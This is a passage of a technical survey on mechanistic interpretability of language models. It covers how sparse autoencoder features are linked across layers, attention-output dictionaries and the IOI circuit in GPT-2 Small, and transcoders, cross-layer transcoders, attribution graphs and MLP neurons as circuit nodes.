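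In a second, causal test, Laptev and colleagues removed the matched feature from the model's activations at one token in layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the residual feature turned off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the ranking carries causal information. When a feature had active matches in both the residual stream and a sublayer, they usually had to remove all of them to turn it off. In many cases, without any active match, the feature was as likely to stay on as to turn off.

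The matching must therefore miss some causes. It misses combinations like the one in the Granny Smith circuit, where two features contribute to a third but neither closely matches it. It also misses information from other tokens, because the removal affected only the token where the feature was active.

The labels are least reliable for attention. Few features in Gemma seemed to come from it, but Laptev and colleagues suspect they hadn't trained their attention autoencoders well enough. A poor attention dictionary makes attention look unimportant, because features that attention wrote have no match in the dictionary. Attention was a much more common source with Llama Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The increase in carried-over features towards the end of the model appeared with both collections.

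Laptev and colleagues also tested the matches by steering, or changing feature activations to influence the model's output. They started from ten features about physics, followed their matches through the layers, and weakened them while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. Another language model rated the text for scientific content and coherence. Weakening the matched features in all layers up to a chosen one suppressed the topic better than doing so in a single layer, and both worked better than weakening only the original ten. Strengthening features across many layers made a topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

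These results support the links between layers more strongly than they support the labels. A chain of related features should help with steering regardless of whether attention or an MLP produced them. The chains can also explain unwanted effects of an edit. For example, other researchers had found that strongly boosting a layer 12 feature for London produced text about fashion, and the matching features in earlier layers were about fashion.

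### How long a feature lasts

If a residual feature passed through many layers unchanged, a single dictionary could cover the whole stream, and the feature's copies at those layers would become one node. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training one autoencoder on the residual stream of all layers together. They treated the vector after each layer as a separate training example and mostly used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

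To measure persistence, they divided a feature's activation at each layer by its total over all layers for the same token, then took the variance of the resulting distribution over layers. The variance is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, 0.25 if it is equally active at layers 3 and 4, and 2.9 if it is spread evenly over six layers.

For a single token, features were often active at only one layer. Over many tokens, the same features appeared at several layers, and the variance was about a hundred times larger. Features spread over more layers in larger models, where the residual streams of neighbouring layers are also more alike. Lawson and colleagues then applied a learned linear transformation to each layer, in case the layers represent the same information in different coordinates, but this made little difference.

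This can be compatible with the finding that most late features in Gemma come from preceding layers, because Laptev and colleagues link different dictionary entries in neighbouring layers, and those entries need only be similar. If each layer preserves a similarity of 0.8 and changes the direction in a new way, the similarity after five layers is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the last direction would be hard to recognise from the first even though each step looks like a copy. Different model sizes and dictionaries may also explain part of the difference between the findings. Either way, one shared dictionary is unlikely to remove all the pass-through nodes from a residual-only graph, and matching layer by layer seems safer.

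### Finding edges by regression

Even with residual features alone, scoring all edges takes many backward passes. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid them with a method called CircuitLasso. They run the model once on each text, store the features, and then predict each layer's features from those of the layer before. If Z₁ and Z₂ hold the features of two successive layers over all texts, they find the matrix A that minimises

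‖Z₂ − Aᵀ Z₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The second term, the sum of the absolute values in A, pushes most entries to zero. The nonzero entries are the edges.

Yin and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small with OpenAI's existing autoencoders. These cover all sublayers, but the graph uses only the output of each layer, averaged over tokens. The result is close to what the user in the LessWrong thread wanted. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, so A has over a billion entries for a single pair of sites. A residual-only graph needs one such matrix per layer transition, while a graph with all components needs six: from the incoming stream to attention, the MLP and the outgoing stream, from attention to the MLP, and from each sublayer to the outgoing stream.

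The texts were 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Some edges look like pass-through features, such as a chain for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. Others do not look like computation, such as an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature, which Yin and colleagues call a spurious correlation, probably due to words that often occur together. Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. In a sentence like "He said that himself was hungry", both features are active somewhere in the sentence, so the regression can connect them even if the model never connects them.

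The graph also ends in the dataset's grammaticality label instead of GPT-2's own next-token prediction. At the chosen λ, the last layer's features predict this label with 72.8% accuracy on new sentences, compared with 69.1% under a penalty so strong that almost no features remain. The features at the end of the graph therefore add less than four percentage points, which leaves little behaviour for the earlier layers to explain.

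Yin and colleagues tested their method on small transformers with known circuits. It averaged 3.2 wrong or missing edges, compared with 3.0 for a leading gradient-based method, and took a third of the time. On the 16 synthetic models, however, it found only 40% of the true edges on average, compared with 49% for the gradient-based method. The nodes were whole components such as attention layers, so the test did not measure accuracy for autoencoder features.

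For the CoLA circuits, ablating features gave results similar to those of Marks and colleagues' method. To make the comparison fair, Yin and colleagues had first removed the error nodes and the attention and MLP autoencoders from that method. Both methods therefore used only residual-stream autoencoders, so the experiment can't show what attention and MLP features would have added.

Yin and colleagues' most useful result for choosing sites comes from the biographies of professors and nurses. Marks and colleagues had used SHIFT to search all components for gender features. Yin and colleagues used one residual dictionary at one layer, trained a sparse linear classifier on its features, and set the gender features to zero. The accuracies below are percentages measured after retraining, and the times exclude retraining and human inspection.

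| Model | Time (SHIFT / one dictionary) | Profession (SHIFT / one dictionary) | Worst group (SHIFT / one dictionary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 258 s / 37 s | 93.1 / 94.2 | 89.0 / 88.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 371 s / 47 s | 94.2 / 95.1 | 92.4 / 92.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 908 s / 107 s | 96.0 / 96.9 | 90.3 / 91.5 |

The single dictionary did about as well in roughly an eighth of the time. Its small advantage in Gemma 2 2B nearly disappears when compared with the slightly higher figures that Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT. So attention and MLP features brought no measurable benefit for this edit.

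The new classifier takes the feature activations as input, so any gender information left in the reconstruction error can't affect it. The classifier that Marks and colleagues repaired takes the model's own activations instead. Anyone correcting an existing classifier of that kind would still have to deal with whatever gender information the dictionary missed.

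## Autoencoders on attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small

Residual dictionaries describe everything a layer can read from the stream. Two groups instead decomposed what the sublayers write to it, mostly in GPT-2 Small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, covered only attention. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also covered the embeddings and MLPs, and drew circuits without any residual features. These are early results on a small model, but both groups studied IOI and found the same detail that the analysis of its attention heads had missed.

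### Splitting a feature by head and by token

For each layer, Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the attention output before the projection, where each head has its own block of 64 numbers. In most layers, 15 to 21 features are active per token. They inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them.

The blocks make it possible to divide up a feature's activation. Let w_h be the part of the feature's encoder row that belongs to head h, and V_h(s) the vector that this head takes from position s. Before the ReLU, and without the bias, the feature's activation at position t is

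f(t) = Σ_h Σₛ A_h(t,s) · w_h · V_h(s)

With the attention weights A_h(t,s) fixed at their values from the actual run, this is a sum with one term for each head and source token. Kissane and colleagues call the split direct feature attribution. Suppose a feature marks text inside a question that starts with "Which". One head gives "Which" a weight of 0.8, and the dot product w_h · V_h is 2.5. A second head gives "Which" a weight of 0.5, with a dot product of 1.0, and all other terms add up to 0.1. The activation is then 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.6, of which 2.5 comes from "Which".

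Kissane and colleagues found a feature of this kind in a two-layer test model, and three heads contributed substantially to it. When the feature's activation was above 2, the "Which" tokens explained over 95% of its variance.

For a residual feature, the same split covers only the attention part of each edge, which also has skip and MLP parts. An attention feature comes only from the output of one layer's heads, so the terms for heads and tokens account for all of it except the bias.

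Attention dictionaries also show what heads do in general. For each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features with the largest share of their decoder weights in that head's block. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs.

The features also revealed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens in a row, while head 5.5 needs only one. To test this, Kissane and colleagues took text with longer matches and replaced the second-to-last matching token. The average attention of head 5.1 to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5 stayed at 0.43. Because this test doesn't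 require an autoencoder, it is good evidence that the difference suggested by the features is real.

### Tracing a feature back through the layers

Recursive direct feature attribution repeats the split to follow a feature back towards the input:

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some position, and find the source token that contributes most to it.
2. Write the residual stream at that token as residual features plus an error, and find the residual feature that contributes most.
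3. Split this residual feature into contributions from the embeddings and from each earlier attention and MLP output.
4. Write one of these attention outputs as attention features, choose one, and start again from the source token.

The method holds the normalisation and the attention patterns fixed, so every step is linear. It depends on residual dictionaries, which Kissane and colleagues took from earlier work by Joseph Bloom. An attention feature shows what information the heads moved, but residual features are needed to identify what they read at the source token.

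In one example, GPT-2 Small should continue "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" with "he". For the strongest attention feature in layer 10, the token "is" contributes 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11. One of the residual features at "is" traces back to a layer 2 attention feature that is active on tokens after "Dave". The model therefore seems to have stored information about Dave at "is" and retrieved it from there.

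The same example shows how fragile such a trace can be. At "is", the residual dictionary's error makes the largest single contribution, 0.13 of the 0.52. The residual feature that leads to "Dave" gets its largest contribution from the MLP in layer 5, where the trace has to stop because the MLP is not linear. The path through "Dave" is one of several, and the method selects it partly because the method can trace through attention but not through MLPs.

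### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues found that in IOI, the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name. They left open whether this signal encodes, for example, the name's place in the sentence or the distance between its two occurrences. Kissane and colleagues found that the model mainly encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

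Kissane and colleagues started with the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction heads, at the second "John". They wrote it as features plus an error and set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three reduced the average lead of the right name by more than 0.2 when zeroed. Removing the error had a comparatively minor effect. All three features respond to repeated tokens. Two of them matter when the sentence begins "When John and Mary", and seem to indicate that the repeated token came before "and". The third matters when it begins "When Mary and John", and indicates that the token came after "and". The same three stood out when features were removed only from what the S-inhibition heads copy.

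A head-level analysis could easily miss this. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the word after the first "John", which is "and" in one sentence and "went" in the other. The attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases, but the head copies different information.

Two further experiments tested the hypothesis without autoencoders. Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered sentence. They then measured how much of the right name's lead remained, where 0% is the lead with both outputs set to zero. In the first experiment, the altered sentence had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Only the repeated name's order relative to "and" stayed the same, yet 93% of the lead remained. In the second, they only changed "and" to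 "alongside", and 43% remained. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus").

Together these results rule out absolute position and distance as the main signal. The evidence that "and" is the main signal is weaker, because a substantial part of the lead remains without it. Some of that remainder may come from the identity of the repeated name, which the second experiment left intact. The features may also respond weakly to other connecting words, which would explain why "plus" does best. A similar feature in layer 3 also responds to "or".

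Kissane and colleagues then asked how the signal affects the scores that a name-mover head gives to positions. They represented the attending position with layer 5 attention features, which an S-inhibition head carries to the end of the sentence, and the attended position with residual features at the second name. Eight pairs of these features explained 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, while all pairs that include an error term explained about 15%. The two residual features in the eight pairs respond to names after "and".

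For "When Mary and John", the pairs lower attention to "John", as the term S-inhibition suggests. For "When John and Mary", they instead raise attention to "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads sometimes promote the correct name directly.

Residual features alone could probably have led to the same hypothesis. The output of layer 5 goes into the stream, so a residual dictionary after that layer receives the signal. The residual features for names after "and" show that such dictionaries can represent this kind of information. The experiments that confirmed the hypothesis used no dictionary. But a residual dictionary also has to represent everything else at the second "John", including the name itself, and in Gemma 2 9B such name features made IOI circuits hard to analyse. The attention dictionary made the search easier because it represented only what layer 5 had brought in from other tokens.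 It also let Kissane and colleagues link the features to particular heads. Nobody seems to have repeated the search with only residual features.

The attention dictionaries were not good enough for a complete IOI circuit. Kissane and colleagues replaced attention outputs with their reconstructions, one layer at a time. In layers 1 to 6, the correct name kept its lead over the wrong one. In layers 0, 7 and 8, the lead fell noticeably. In layers 9 to 11 it rose, but the model's predictions changed so much that Kissane and colleagues suspected damage there too. Layers 7 to 11 contain the S-inhibition and name-mover heads, so the dictionaries fail at the steps that choose and copy the answer. The paper suggests that late layers have many features for individual names, each too rare to learn well.

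### A graph without residual dictionaries

Ge and colleagues build on the fact that the stream is the sum of everything written to it. If each of these outputs has a dictionary, then the stream at any point is

x = p + Σ_S (Σᵢ fᵢ^S vᵢ^S + ε^S)

where S runs over the token embedding and all attention and MLP sublayers so far, and p is the position embedding. Each S has its own features, with activations fᵢ^S and directions vᵢ^S, and its own error ε^S. A later sublayer reads this sum, so a feature written in layer 0 can have an edge straight to layer 5.

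An ordinary autoencoder on the MLP output would describe what the MLP wrote, but not how it depends on earlier features. Ge and colleagues therefore trained what they call a skip SAE, an early version of the transcoder. It takes the stream before the MLP as its input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

f = ReLU(E x + c)

ŷ = D f

An earlier feature with activation fᵢ and direction vᵢ adds fᵢ (eⱼ · vᵢ) to the input of feature j's ReLU, where eⱼ is the row of E for feature j. The factor eⱼ · vᵢ is the same for every prompt, unlike the weight of an edge through the MLP's own neurons. Feature j can still be off on another prompt if other features push its ReLU input below zero.

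Attribution in this graph is exact if the attention patterns are held fixed and the skip SAE replaces the MLP. The second condition matters because the attributions then describe the skip SAE's computation rather than the MLP's, and whatever the skip SAE misses goes into an error node.

A node's score is its activation times the gradient of the target with respect to that activation. Hierarchical attribution works backwards from the target and stops the gradient at each node whose score is below the threshold. Like Kim and colleagues' backward search in vision transformers, it excludes from a feature's score any effects that pass through nodes outside the circuit. Across 20 IOI sentences and 30 thresholds, it consistently recovered more of the target logit with the same number of nodes than removing low-scoring nodes after computing all the scores.

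The target's activation then equals the sum of the scores of the graph's leaves, which are the embedding features, the position embedding and the errors. (The proof omits the encoder's offsets c, which would need their own leaves.) Ge and colleagues remove the errors and use the remaining sum to evaluate a circuit without ablating anything, so they don't trigger compensation by backup heads. The result is the share of the target's activation attributed to the circuit in the original run, so it isn't comparable to faithfulness scores, which come from ablations.

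The published algorithm also removes nodes with large negative scores, because it drops every node that scores below a positive threshold. Marks and colleagues use absolute values, so they keep features that work against the answer.

### Brackets and a repeated "WebM"

One of the circuits shows why negative contributions matter. It includes a layer 1 attention feature that is active inside square brackets. Ge and colleagues examined this feature on sequences like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", where its main source is a layer 0 MLP feature for opening brackets. The MLP feature contributes 104% of the activation at "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". These shares exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. On average, 84% of the MLP feature's contribution comes through a single head.

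A figure of 314% means that all other contributions at "3" add up to −214%. Most of the suppression comes from a layer 0 feature for closing brackets, through the same head, because one of the two pairs of brackets has already closed. A circuit with only the positive contributions would give the feature more than three times its real activation.

A second circuit has edges across longer distances in the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM". At the second "Web", a layer 5 attention feature predicts "M". A single layer 0 MLP feature for "M", at the first occurrence, supplies 35% of the attention feature's activation. Seven other features, from attention in layer 0 and MLPs in later layers, add another 33% and mark the token as either "M" or a capital letter. Most of this comes through head 5.1. This fits Kissane and colleagues' findings about the head,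 because two consecutive tokens, "in" and "Web", match the earlier text.

Ge and colleagues also explain why the head attends to the first "M". The largest contributions to the attention score come from a feature for "Web" at the current token, paired with features at "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web". A head in layer 2 wrote these features at "M".

For IOI, Ge and colleagues compared a sentence beginning "When John and Mary" with one beginning "When Mary and John". The same heads are involved in both, but the features differ. In the first sentence, one feature marks "Mary" as a name after "and", and the model retrieves it at the end of the sentence. In the second, "Mary" has a feature for a likely main topic of the text, and the model retrieves that instead. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on a single pair of sentences. Still, they arrived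 at the role of "and" with different dictionaries and a different method, so the finding is less likely to be an artefact of either.

### What dropping residual features changes

A residual-only graph with a dictionary after every layer would need four pass-through features to carry the "M" from layer 0 to layer 5, while the sublayer graph needs none. The sublayer graph still has some repetition because several sublayers write their own version of the same information, as the seven additional features for "M" show.

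A graph without residual features has more possible connections. In GPT-2 Small, the embedding, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs all write to the residual stream, and each of these 25 components can affect every later one. This makes 300 pairs of dictionaries, compared with 12 successive pairs in a residual-only graph that includes the embedding.

Describing the stream itself also takes many more features with attention and MLP autoencoders. Ge and colleagues trained residual autoencoders too, although their circuits don't use them, and report how many features are active per token at each site. After the first ten layers, one residual dictionary describes the stream with about 115 active features, while the dictionaries for the 20 sublayers that wrote to it have about 1,560 in total. A circuit for one behaviour keeps only a few of these, but the residual dictionary gives a much shorter description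 of what the model represents at this point.

A single attention output is not always simpler than the residual stream. In layer 5, the attention dictionary has 127 active features per token and explains 82% of the variance, while the residual dictionary just after it has 76 and explains 90%.

Errors also build up differently. The attention dictionaries miss 8 to 31% of the variance and the skip SAEs miss 6 to 27%, compared with 1 to 15% for the residual dictionaries. After ten layers, the sum contains 20 such errors plus the embedding's error. Anthropic's researchers later saw a similar build-up in their own trials.

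Training autoencoders on both attention and MLP outputs also takes longer. Each of Ge and colleagues' autoencoders took 20 hours on one GPU, so the 24 for attention and MLPs took 480 GPU-hours. Training one residual-stream autoencoder per layer would take half that.

### Attention dictionaries since 2024

Later work has mostly used attention dictionaries together with residual ones, as Marks et al. and Kharlapenko et al. did to find circuits in Gemma.

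Attention dictionaries have been hard to train at scale because many of their features are dead, meaning that they never become active. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, offer an explanation. (The first author is not the Wang of the IOI study.) They measured how evenly activations spread over the available dimensions. If σₖ are the singular values of a matrix of activations and pₖ is σₖ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

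exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while two in the ratio 9 to 1 give about 1.4. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, the effective rank of attention outputs is only about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A new dictionary starts with random directions, and attention outputs hardly vary along many of them.

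Their remedy is to initialise the features in the directions that the outputs use. Combined with an optimiser that updates only active features, this reduced dead features from 87% to under 1% in a million-feature dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and improved reconstruction. They found a strong correlation between low rank and dead features but did not establish the cause, and they did not test the new dictionaries in circuits. Laptev and colleagues' search for the origins of residual features would be worth repeating with these dictionaries, because poorly trained attention dictionaries may have skewed its results.

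## Transcoders and neurons: how the MLP step is represented

Kissane and colleagues had to stop their traces through GPT-2 Small at every MLP. An SAE on the MLP's output would not have helped, because it identifies the features in that output but not the input features that caused them.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames, present before the MLP, that matters on one prompt for some feature after it. Patching or taking a gradient on that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, or whether there are prompts on which the Polish feature is active and the later one stays off, because the result holds only for that prompt. An SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons, so nobody can write down the conditions under which the earlier feature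 affects the later one. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure, but that figure no longer describes any particular prompt.

### Reconstructing an MLP and replacing it

Let x be the vector that the MLP reads and y the vector that it writes. An SAE on the output and a transcoder have the same parts, an encoder E with offsets c and a decoder D. They differ in what goes into the encoder. Leaving out the decoder's offset, training minimises

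SAE: ‖y − D · ReLU(E y + c)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

transcoder: ‖y − D · ReLU(E x + c)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The SAE takes the MLP's output y as input, so the MLP must run first. The transcoder estimates y from the MLP's input x, so it can replace the MLP, as the skip SAEs of Ge and colleagues do in their circuits.

As in those circuits, an earlier feature with activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ contributes zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of a later feature with encoder direction eⱼ. The weight dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues extend this to features at earlier tokens by tracing eⱼ back through the attention heads while holding the attention patterns fixed.

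The dot product of eⱼ with each token's embedding also ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so this feature presumably responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

However, a fixed weight doesn't prove that the model ever uses the connection. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. When they listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had nothing to do with games. The list improved once they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. A usable map of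 the fixed connections therefore depends on data, though on a whole corpus rather than one prompt.

### Whether a transcoder is a worse dictionary

In two studies, transcoders reconstructed the MLP output as well as SAEs or better, even though an SAE gets that output as its input. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP output with each trained network's output in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models of 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then measured how much the model's loss rose. At a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. They tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both kinds on the image generator FLUX.1 with identical settings and found transcoders comparable or modestly better in all six places where it compared them.

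Dunefsky and colleagues also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which. The SAE here was trained on the MLP's input. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. The difference was larger for features that seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, which made up 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features and 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features.

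None of these tests can show whether the features are the right ones, because the right ones are unknown. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model in which the right features are known. It has five layers, was trained on children's stories, and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer and looked in each for the feature closest to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Reconstruction error was 1% for the transcoder and 3.8% for the SAE.

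The test favors the transcoder, which had the same width and the same number of active units as the layer it imitated, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly. The SAE had to identify eight vectors from their sum. The transcoder's advantage may be smaller on an ordinary MLP, which isn't built like a transcoder.

### A semicolon and a war

To test whether the fixed weights are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to explain features of GPT-2 Small without reading any text that activates them. They could see which earlier features contributed and which tokens those features respond to, but not the prompt.

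One transcoder feature in layer 8 drew on features for semicolons at the current token, years such as 1973 and 1967 one token earlier, surnames two tokens earlier, and an opening bracket further back. The researchers guessed that it marks semicolons inside citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Residual SAEs could well have had features for surnames, years and semicolons. But the researchers identified the surname feature by its fixed weights from first-layer features, and those weights run through MLPs, where SAEs provide only gradients that hold for one prompt.

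In their second case, Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 37, and earlier researchers had found that the MLP in layer 10 contributes heavily to this behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the layer's features and neurons by how much their activations vary over 100 such prompts, kept the top k and set the rest to zero. For k below 24, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. Performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally, and even the complete transcoder didn't restore the original model's performance. The three features whose activations varied most each respond to a range of starting years and promote the years after it, which gives a simple, approximate account of how the layer compares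 numbers.

### One feature that writes to every later layer

A model often writes the same thing several times. If the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 each reinforce "Copenhagen", four separate transcoders need four Copenhagen features, and the graph shows a chain in which each activates the next. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, merge such chains. A feature belongs to one layer, where it reads the stream, and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With x(l) for the residual stream at layer l, the features there have the activations

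a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

where JumpReLU passes on values above a learned threshold and sets the others to zero. The estimate of the MLP output in layer l adds up what all features so far write there:

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) · a(k), for k from 1 to l

Training minimises the squared error of ŷ summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The feature in layer 5 can now supply the information about Copenhagen that all four MLPs add to the residual stream, so the chain becomes one node.

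On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder had features in layer 1 instead. Ameisen and colleagues published a pair of graphs for one prompt about capitals, in which the average path from a token to the output has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

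Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders avoid the pass-through features of a residual-only graph, because an edge can run directly from layer 2 to layer 10. Cross-layer transcoders also remove repeated writing.

But the repeated writing may be part of how the model works. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other layer by layer. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself does this, the cross-layer graph gets the mechanism wrong while getting the output right.

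They tested the replacement on an 18-layer research model by swapping every MLP's output for its estimate and letting attention run as usual. The test used only prompts that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. With 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, so it is a rough copy. Cross-layer transcoders matched the model more often than ordinary ones, and both did much better than a baseline that keeps the model's own neurons and zeroes those below a threshold.

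Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Each feature needs, on average, about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 for two million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for five million on Gemma 2 9B. They found that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders were still better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and comparable on others, because they need fewer features.

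### Frozen attention, exact edges and error nodes

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first make the copy exact. They run the original model, record the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps, and hold both at these values. At every layer and token they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the estimate. The resulting "local replacement model" gives the same output as the original on this prompt, and the only nonlinear steps left in it are the thresholds of the features. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

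edge = a_s · Σ e_t · J(l) · d_s(l), for l from the source's layer up to the layer before the target's

Here d_s(l) is the vector that s writes in layer l, e_t is the target's encoder direction, and the matrix J(l) collects every route from layer l to the target through skip connections and frozen heads. If s has an activation of 2 and the three vectors it writes before the target contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 per unit of activation, the edge is 1.2. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call the network these edges form an attribution graph.

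As in the work of Ge and colleagues, freezing the attention patterns makes the edges between tokens exact but leaves out any influence on where the heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the patterns fixed when they test a graph by suppressing features, so these tests cannot detect this influence either.

The edges are exact for the local replacement model, but not necessarily for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two by making the same small change in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph can therefore reproduce the output perfectly on the prompt it was built for and still be wrong about the effect of weakening a feature.

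Error nodes hold the part of the MLP output that the transcoders fail to reconstruct. In an attribution graph they have no incoming edges, though they can in the graphs of Marks and colleagues, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the input tokens with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with ordinary ones. A more lenient score, which measures the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, was 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with ordinary ones. Shorter paths in the cross-layer graph would explain why only the first measure differed much. If each node drew 20% of its input from errors, a path of 2.3 steps would keep 60% of its influence and a path of 3.7 steps would keep 44%.

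In some cases, error nodes dominate part of the graph. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had prompted the refusal.

Transcoder features for the greater-than task can be checked against an earlier, independent analysis of neurons. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, with about 590,000 features and a token accuracy of 59%. On "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", several of the influential features activate just before large numbers in ordinary text, which fits the task. Their effects on the output fit less well. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favours years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another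 has an effect only when the starting year is 11. The neurons in the earlier analysis raise the years after the given one and lower those before it, across many starting years. The mismatch may come from how the features were selected, since Goodfire used one prompt, while Dunefsky and colleagues used 100 and found features closer to the neurons. Alternatively, the transcoders may have learned to produce similar outputs by a different method.

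### The neurons inside the MLP

All these designs start from the belief that the MLP's own neurons are useless as nodes. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier circuit work looked at the wrong numbers. In Llama models, an MLP computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

y = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number. The entries of h are the neurons, and the last matrix, the down-projection, mixes them into y. In the neuron baseline of Marks and colleagues, an MLP "neuron" was a coordinate of y. The model has no reason to line anything up with those coordinates. It does have a reason to line things up with the entries of h, because SiLU and the multiplication act on each entry separately.

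Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the four agreement tasks, ranking nodes by integrated gradients with ten steps. They found that circuits made of entries of h were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of y with the same faithfulness and completeness. They found the same factor in Gemma 2 2B and a similarly large advantage in Gemma 2 9B.

All three kinds of MLP node have the same zero point, so this comparison avoids a problem that affects comparisons between sites. Because y is a linear function of h, replacing every neuron in Llama with its average has the same effect as replacing every MLP output with its average. The same holds for an SAE on the output, provided its error node is replaced too.

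With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Scoring nodes with RelP instead removed this difference. Like an attribution graph, RelP holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. It also fixes SiLU's factor for each neuron at its value on the prompt, which leaves the MLP as a product of two linear functions. An ordinary gradient counts this product twice. If the gate side is 2 and the other side is 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each side by its gradient gives 6 and 6, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each product so that the contributions add up to the output. It needs one backward pass instead of ten. These changes affect only the scores, and Arora and colleagues evaluate the circuits in the unmodified model.

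With RelP, about 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0. This is a very small circuit, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and each is counted separately at every token position. Circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs were about as small, but they benefited from error nodes. RelP's advantage may be limited to small units. On a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, it scored no better on average than one form of ordinary attribution patching.

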